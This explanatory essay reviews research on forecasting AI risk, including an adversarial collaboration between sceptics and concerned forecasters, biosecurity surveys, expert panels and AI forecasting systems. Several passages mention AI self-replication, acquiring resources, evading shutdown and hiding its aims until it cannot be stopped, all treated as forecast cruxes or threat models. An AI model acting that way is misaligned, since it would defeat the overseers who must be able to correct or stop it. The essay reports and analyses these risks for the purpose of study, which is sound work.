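In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

Half the participants were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts who had all given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The other half, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion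 a year, for at least a million years.

Some readers of the XPT results had suspected that the two sides never properly engaged with each other. This time the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator. In these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast on the larger question. By the end, each side could give the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did.

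The two groups' forecasts converged only slightly. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six credited events outside the project, namely politicians' and the public's reactions to AI after the release of GPT-4.

### Cruxes that matter to one side

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. All but one resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened, and the researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if it didn't.

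The table gives group medians for some of these questions. The medians in a row may come from different people, so they aren't always consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
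| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |
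| Experts accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 23.8% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said that such a change of mind would make no difference to them. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. That is sensible, but it makes these questions unhelpful as early warnings, because someone still has to work out what evidence would convince the superforecasters.

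Most other strong cruxes also mattered mainly to one side. An accepted solution to alignment would reduce the concerned group's estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' where it was. Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is so hard. Progress in lethal technology would therefore change their estimates, but it made no difference to the median concerned participant.

The groups could disagree sharply about a short-run question even when its answer would not change their long-run forecasts. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the sceptics gave 10%. Yet the median member of each group would not have changed their estimate of the chance of catastrophe either way. The same was true of whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, although people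 who debate AI often treat growth as an important sign.

The sceptics' low initial forecasts also limit how much they can expect any crux to move them. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher. The best question resolving by 2030 was worth 1.15% of the maximum possible information to the median sceptic and 2.43% to the median concerned participant.

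### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also calculated each question's "value of discrimination", or how much its answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. They calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could acquire resources, plan how to copy themselves, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. This question or a quicker version of it was the strongest source of expected agreement for 49 of the 121 pairs.

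For this question, the median pair was a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the researchers call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a single probability of 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

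0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7,

which is about one percentage point, or 5%, smaller than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35%, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

Even this one-point narrowing depends on whose probability goes into the formula. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect their own estimate to fall and Blake's hardly changes. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. The expected narrowing therefore comes from Blake's belief that the evaluators will probably not find these abilities and that Yael will then worry less. If the evaluators do find them, Yael and Blake will be further apart than before.

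The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold to 1%, a stronger response than Blake's. But that is still far below the concerned group's estimate, and the median sceptic gave the event only a 1% chance of happening. Members of the concerned group also disagreed with each other about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would leave less time to prepare, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem by 2030.

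Some answers would probably push the groups apart. The question about alignment researchers would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, because the concerned member expects to become more worried if the researchers don't change their minds, while the sceptic would ignore the result.

### What the answers could show by 2030

Even a remarkable short-run result may change long-run forecasts very little. The mathematics question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or a Millennium Prize problem. A panel would judge whether AI had supplied the key pieces of the solution.

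If the answer was "yes", the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%. The median concerned participant would put it at 20%, slightly lower than if AI had failed. The sceptics gave "yes" a 20% chance, twice the concerned group's estimate. In the XPT, by contrast, the experts, who were more worried about AI, gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI results that later occurred.

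People might still update more than they said they would. They spent about ten minutes on the question, which did not distinguish between a proof in 2026 and one in late 2029. Someone who expected AI to solve such a problem just before the deadline would learn from an early proof that progress was faster than they had thought.

The METR question has a deadline at the end of 2030. A "yes" requires all three abilities, shown in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the 2030 results to show which side's short-run forecasts were more accurate, but they leave open how much that should change anyone's view of the risk by 2100.

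### Disagreements that lie beyond 2030

Assuming a particular short-run result mostly didn't bring the groups' estimates much closer together, as it would have if they had disagreed mainly about what would happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for longer-run explanations.

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

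The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be especially important and hard to automate, as with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software. Companies or governments might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, which the sceptics gave a 20% chance by 2100 and the concerned group gave 4%.

Differences in timing help explain why the two groups' estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were fairly close. Severe harm included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. These estimates are also medians and don't add up to 100%.

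| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The two groups agree less than they appear to. No more than about a quarter of the concerned group were as optimistic about the whole period as the median sceptic. The broad list of outcomes also hides a large disagreement about the worst ones. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The gap was still large when the question included disasters with survivors. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%.

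The participants also disagreed about which events were bad signs. In the conditional tree that Karger and colleagues sketched in 2022, economic growth above 15% in a year made a catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 participants agreed that such growth by 2070 would be a bad sign, but eight thought it would lower the risk and four thought it would make no difference. Some of the eight reasoned that an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control powerful AI. A tree with a single probability on each branch would not show this disagreement.

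The two groups also built their estimates differently. Many sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while many in the concerned group listed the things that would have to go right for it to survive. With five independent steps, each with an even chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 3% if catastrophe requires all five and about 97% if survival requires all five. No result due by 2030 is likely to settle which list better describes the future.

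Later results could be more useful. If AI displaces humans around 2045, the sceptics will have been badly wrong about timing, and good questions about the late 2030s might reveal this in advance. But those questions would take much longer to resolve than most tournament questions.

### How reliable the stated updates are

The concerned group gave contradictory answers to a question about two disasters caused by AI before 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median participant took the disasters as a sign of higher risk, and put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if they happened. When the group spent about an hour on the question, the disasters lowered the median forecast instead, to 17%, compared with 23% if they didn't happen. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

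Participants also misjudged what would influence them. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because policy-makers had started to take notice.

None of these conditional forecasts measures an event's effect on the risk. Strict AI rules might reduce the risk, but a government might pass them only because AI had become alarming. A forecaster could therefore expect the rules to help and still give a higher chance of catastrophe if they were passed. Most participants seem to have answered this way, so a government can't use the forecasts to judge which policies work.

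Each group had only 11 people, so many of the rankings could easily have come out differently. Both the sceptics and the concerned group included people with quite different ideas about how AI might develop, and a median can hide those differences.

### The virology test that AI passed early

FRI's second project concerned a smaller disaster in the near future. According to TIME, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, whether accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

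The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts' median baseline forecast was 0.3%. The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had acquired particular abilities by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about problems in laboratory work. The experts' median for that scenario was 1.5%, five times the baseline, and superforecasters gave similar answers.

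*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent thought AI would not pass this threshold until after 2030. But by April 2025, SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention research organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. That was about two months after the survey ended and at least five years earlier than most respondents had expected.

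The study doesn't quite support TIME's headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. When respondents imagined AI passing the test by early 2026, they were imagining that AI had improved much faster than they expected, and they may have raised their estimates partly for that reason. The 1.5% figure was also a prediction of what they would believe, which may differ from what they did believe once they learned the result.

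The conditional forecasts were more useful for comparing safeguards. The experts put the risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI let half of non-experts produce a virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These estimates are opinions about a hypothetical world, and nobody has measured either policy's effect. But unlike a forecast of the baseline risk alone, they gave governments a reason to prepare before AI reached that level.

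### What forecasters did when results arrived

TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the same people again to see whether they had changed their forecasts as they said they would. A later survey of a different group provides some indirect evidence. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, defined as one that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

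The institute began planning this survey in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists. If the new group had shared the earlier experts' views and updated as those experts said they would, its median should have been about 1.5%. Its median was actually 0.3%, the same as the original baseline, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks with huge economic costs.

That looks like a failure to update, but it could have other explanations. The second group may have started with lower estimates, or may have thought that new safeguards offset the added danger. Some may not have known about the test result, and others may have thought the test was a poor measure of real-world risk. The middle half of the forecasts also spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%, so another sample could easily have had a different median.

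The same survey provides better evidence about how people actually update, because Parry and colleagues questioned many of the same people before and after the result of a randomized trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial with 153 participants, who had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks for which they had little preparation. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models available in mid-2025.

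Most forecasters expected the models to help a great deal. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group would complete the three main tasks, compared with 27% of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the trial found no clear benefit. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. These groups were too small to make much of the difference between them.

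Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing that the AI-assisted group's success rate was only about a fifth of what the median forecaster had predicted. This would be expected to lower their estimates of the outbreak risk, and 26 did lower them, but 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A forecaster who thought that most of the risk came from laboratory accidents or trained scientists had little reason to react to a trial of novices, so a weak reaction was not necessarily stubbornness. The trial also may not have caused all of the change in forecasts, because participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, and no comparison group saw neither. To learn whether people keep to their stated updates, researchers would need to compare each person's conditional forecast with what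 that person later believed.

Parry and colleagues have collected some of the forecasts needed for such a test. They asked people to imagine a 2026 repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Under that scenario, the median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters expected only about 7% of the AI-assisted group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may prove too low, since AI has improved a lot since mid-2025 and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress on tests.

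## Repeated expert panels and AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys the same experts about once a month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. These repeated surveys could show whether the experts revise their forecasts as they said they would. FRI reports that the panel has 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the project was started because people tell conflicting stories about AI, but little research has mapped what these groups believe and why.

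### How revisions can expose bad forecasts

A forecast for 2050 can show signs of error long before 2050. Consistent forecasters can't expect their estimates to move in a particular direction, so if a panel's estimate of some danger rises month after month, the panel was probably too slow to respond to what it already knew.

Estimates can also move too much. For a forecaster who starts at a probability of p and handles evidence well, the squares of all the revisions up to resolution should add up, on average, to

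p(1 − p).

If a forecast starts at 10%, the squares of its later changes should add up to about 0.09 on average. Someone who goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10% and then to 30% again has reached 0.12 in three revisions. One person might have seen an unusual run of news, but a panel that kept doing this on many questions would be overreacting.

The test is weak for tiny probabilities. A forecaster who starts at 0.5% should make revisions whose squares add up to about 0.005, and could swing between 0.5% and 2% every month for nearly two years before exceeding that. Steady forecasts aren't evidence of accuracy either, since forecasts also stay steady when people ignore the news.

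Both checks require the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to repeat a question in the same words, but its surveys, which it calls waves, change topic. Recent waves covered robotics, the economy, geopolitics and AI research. The comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* show another reason wording matters. FRI revised its report after readers found an error in how it had presented the answers to a question that involved predicting other people's judgments. Being sure that a quarter of a panel will call AI progress rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance.

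### Near and distant questions in Wave 9

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about everything from this year's cybercrime losses to catastrophes by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, nearly the same threshold as in the XPT. FRI asked panellists to imagine two versions of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI:

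| Deadline | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These scenarios make AI's abilities in 2030 a short-run indicator of risk in 2100. If they were the only possibilities and equally likely, the forecast for 2100 would be 6%, and learning which one had occurred would reduce the uncertainty by about 2.8%, on the measure McCaslin and colleagues used. The third-best question in their study scored 1.68%, though it concerned extinction. But the LEAP scenarios are much harder to resolve than a question about revenue, because somebody has to judge whether AI matches the best humans at nearly everything.

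The gap between the scenarios for 2100 is also close to the gap between superforecasters (2%) and AI experts (12%) in the XPT. This doesn't necessarily mean that the XPT groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, since the sceptics in the later adversarial collaboration expected AI to become very capable and still thought catastrophe unlikely.

Panellists also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Some argued that AI was becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. If they are right, a question about deaths "caused by AI" will become harder to resolve as AI spreads.

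The panel considers a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% to 18% by that date. They most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

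Another question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters gave this an even chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order was substantial evidence about whether governments would intervene, but it didn't resolve the question because Anthropic had already released the models.

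The cybercrime forecasts will provide an earlier check. Losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. An early total near the rapid-progress forecast would be some evidence that AI was heading toward that scenario, although the total can also rise because more victims report their losses.

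Accurate forecasts about cybercrime wouldn't validate the forecasts for 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between these two kinds of forecast in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan considers LEAP extremely valuable, but both think current estimates of existential risk are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

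### The MIT Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported much more alarming estimates. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the five years to late 2030, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. All three rounds took place in late 2025. Revisions in such a short Delphi study mostly come from experts persuading one another or clearing up misunderstandings, whereas LEAP's revisions can reflect months of events.

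The experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), and 16.6% for competition between AI developers or states. With pragmatic efforts to reduce the dangers, the estimates were still above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them.

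"Catastrophic" meant something much milder than in LEAP. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths (roughly an eight-hundredth of LEAP's threshold), more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equally bad, and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to quantify.

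The figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the mean is 13.5% and the median is 5%. LEAP reports medians, which could explain part of the difference between the studies. The Delphi study's inclusion of gradual harms like unemployment, which wouldn't count as events in LEAP, could also contribute.

The 24 risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The probabilities therefore can't be combined as if the risks were independent. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each and the other six had 5% each, doing so would give an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

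The study describes its results as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and 10% as a reference level for comparing risks. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, noting that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the study, because a small change in the definition of catastrophe could move several risks across the 10% level. The ranking of the risks is probably more useful than the percentages.

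### From billion-dollar losses to mass death

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses AI systems to make repeated forecasts. Tim Harford reported in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that Tetlock is part of the project. The systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

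The AI forecasters' 8.5% covers a shorter period than the XPT superforecasters' 9%, which was for 2100. If the annual risk implied by the 8.5% stayed constant for the rest of the century, the total risk by 2100 would be about 24%.

Harford suggests that we may be able to learn about larger risks from smaller, observable losses. Regular billion-pound losses would let researchers check how accurate the AI forecasters are. The losses might also be evidence of how likely a much bigger disaster is, but this requires the stronger assumption that small and large disasters happen in similar ways.

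Suppose that AI errors in infrastructure cause a serious accident every two years, and that one in a million such accidents grows into a global catastrophe. Suppose also that AI helps someone cause a dangerous disease outbreak once every 50 years, and that one outbreak in 100 becomes a catastrophe. The annual risk of catastrophe is then

0.5 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02%.

Nearly all of the risk of catastrophe comes from disease. If infrastructure accidents became twice as common, the total number of incidents would almost double, but the risk of catastrophe would rise by only 0.25%. If disease outbreaks doubled instead, the total would rise by 4% and the risk would almost double. A forecaster who tracked only the total would badly misjudge the change in risk in both cases.

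Counting each kind of incident separately would solve much of this problem. This works best where damage grows by the same process at every size, as it might when malicious software spreads from a few companies to thousands. Even then, fat tails make it hard to extrapolate from common losses to the largest ones. Separate counts help least with dangers that have no smaller version, such as an AI system that hides its aims until nobody can stop it, because there would be no early losses to count.

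Small disasters can also reduce the risk of large ones. Some LEAP panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed 10% of humanity. A rise in billion-dollar losses could therefore suggest that the technology is more dangerous but also make protective rules more likely, and forecasters could not tell from the loss figures alone which mattered more.

### How good AI forecasters are on short-run questions

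By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast short-run events about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares the two on ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of questions drawn from forecasting and betting sites and from statistical series such as share prices and economic data. In October 2025, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model FRI had tested. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI scores and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

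AI reached that level slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its score was compatible with accuracy equal to the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and it ranked above their median on questions from forecasting and betting sites.

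The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of what makes superforecasters good. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the criticism is fair. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

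Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy betting markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices FRI had shown it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August and found none that demonstrably beat the market price after correcting for the number of tests. That correction is strict enough that it would hide a modest advantage. The superforecasters' median also failed the test, so the result is no reason to prefer human forecasters to AI systems.

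Live contests such as the Metaculus Cup, in which people and machines predict the same events over a season, avoid the problem of an old human baseline. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the contest that ended in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won before. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future (2026) that such tournaments are like exhibition matches and can't establish that AI is the equal of human forecasters. AI agents held five of the top ten places at the time. The spring cup had only about fifty questions, so luck had a large influence on who won.

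Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best and trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the quality of the systems matters as well as their number.

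All of this evidence concerns short horizons. The 297 scored questions in the spring comparison resolved between January and May 2026, according to Metaculus. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the resolved questions on ForecastBench also lean towards the shortest horizons.

### Distant, conditional and causal questions

AI forecasters will answer questions about 2040. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by then. It read 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

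This agreement could reflect a shared mistake, as it could among teams in reciprocal scoring. FutureSearch's system also predicted that halving infections would be very hard "without transformative AI acceleration", so its answer depends on a second forecast, about AI, which could also be wrong.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes FRI's efforts to find the limits of AI forecasters' skill. About a year earlier, FRI had tested AI forecasters on conditional questions. They did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea. FRI's researchers thought the AI forecasters had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. The researchers were preparing a new test.

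Policy-makers usually want a causal forecast of what a policy would change, which is even harder to make. In a hypothetical example, AI has an even chance of becoming alarming, and strict safety rules would cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth whether or not it does.

| | Chance that rules pass | Risk with rules | Risk without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes alarming | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| AI does not | 20% | 0.8% | 1% |

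Governments mostly pass the rules when AI is alarming, so an accurate conditional forecast would give a 6.6% risk if the rules pass and 2.8% if they don't. The rules would appear to more than double the risk. To find their effect, a forecaster has to weight the alarming and ordinary cases equally both with and without the rules. The risk is then 4.4% with the rules and 5.5% without them.

Real decisions involve many such background conditions. There are soon too many combinations for people to judge, as in McCaslin and colleagues' surveys, but an AI system can work through them easily. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company is trying something similar, and that nobody has studied how well it works. The calculation can still leave out an important condition that nobody thought of. It also depends on the system's individual conditional forecasts, and FRI found that AI is weak at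 making these.

### The five per cent forecast

Forecasters have made some of their most conspicuous mistakes about AI progress. Participants in the XPT underestimated it in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics before the end of the year.

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). A computer could check the proof line by line, and the community that maintains the checking software certified it the next day.

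Claude's proof came four years before the 2030 deadline used in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Neither side had thought such a result likely by then, or expected it to change their view of the danger much.

A single outcome that forecasters considered 5% likely doesn't show that they forecast badly, since one in 20 such events should happen. But there was another surprise. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus's forecasters had given a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Metaculus Cup, and a bot won.

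Alexander reports that FRI's researchers disagree about how to interpret the pattern. Some think the failures amount to one large mistake, because the same advances drive most AI results, and expect future forecasts to be more accurate. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly for AI. Forecasters might do better by reasoning from a big idea, such as that AI tends to improve predictably as developers use more computing power, although this approach has produced worse forecasts in most fields.

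Lists of surprising AI successes leave out cases where forecasters expected too much. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues studied, for instance, AI helped novices much less than most forecasters predicted. Researchers could avoid this bias by choosing a large set of questions in advance and counting errors in both directions.

According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI's researchers say that telling AI forecasters to assume rapid AI progress doesn't work, because the systems raise their estimates on every AI question without thinking through the consequences. Separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress, as in Wave 9, are more promising. If those are the only two scenarios, a forecaster who uses the median expert's numbers and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6%. If the right chance was 60%, the risk would be 6.8%. The forecaster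 could correct the chance of rapid progress without redoing the forecasts within each scenario, provided those were sound.

### Replaying a game

A strategy game lets researchers see how often events would have turned out differently, which history doesn't show. FRI is using Freeciv, a free version of the game *Civilization*, in which players build cities, develop technology and fight wars. As Astral Codex Ten explains, researchers can load a saved game, play it forward many times and observe the range of outcomes. They can also change one thing, such as an alliance, and measure the effect of the change directly.

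Replays would make small probabilities much easier to test. An event with a one-in-1,000 chance should happen about 100 times in 100,000 replays, enough to measure its frequency to within roughly 20%. Getting the same precision from real events would require 100,000 comparable cases.

The main uncertainty is whether skill at forecasting the game carries over to the real world. Alexander's case for the method requires accuracy to drop by a similar amount in both when moving from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones, even if AI forecasts one better than the other. That is plausible, but a game has fixed rules and a known list of technologies, while a forecaster of existential risk has to consider inventions that nobody has described. If a system handles causal questions badly even in Freeciv, that would be good evidence against trusting it on real policies, but success there would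 be weaker evidence for trusting it.

### Forecasting the past from old text

To test long-range forecasting, researchers would ideally ask an AI with no knowledge of modern events to forecast them. Astral Codex Ten calls this the dream experiment. For example, a model trained only on text written before 1930 could forecast events in 1931, 1935 and 1955. Researchers could score all its answers the same day because the outcomes are already known.

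Such a test could help replace the guesses in Karger and colleagues' model of how accuracy declines. In their model, 25-year forecasts keep 32% of the accuracy of one-year forecasts at the faster rate of decay and 66% at the slower rate. Comparing an AI model's answers to matched questions at both horizons could show which figure is closer, at least for that model's forecasts.

Knowledge of the future can leak into these tests. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a scanned newspaper may have the wrong date. People writing the questions today also know which events turned out to matter. If they ask a model trained on text up to 1930 about nuclear weapons but not about the many inventions that failed, their choice of questions hints at what happened.

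Companies already run a short-range version of this experiment. They give a modern system a snapshot of past information and have it forecast events that have since resolved, so they can repeat the test whenever they change the system. The model may have learned the outcome in training, and a search tool may return a page edited afterwards, so the Hindustan Times's description of this as wiping the bot's memory may be inaccurate. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, warns that some claims of parity with human forecasters rest on such tests.

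A modest leak of answers can give a system an impressive score. If a system that would otherwise match GPT-4.5's average Brier score of 0.101 already knew the answers to a fifth of the questions, and those questions were of average difficulty, its score would fall to 0.081. That would equal the superforecasters' score without the system being any better at forecasting.

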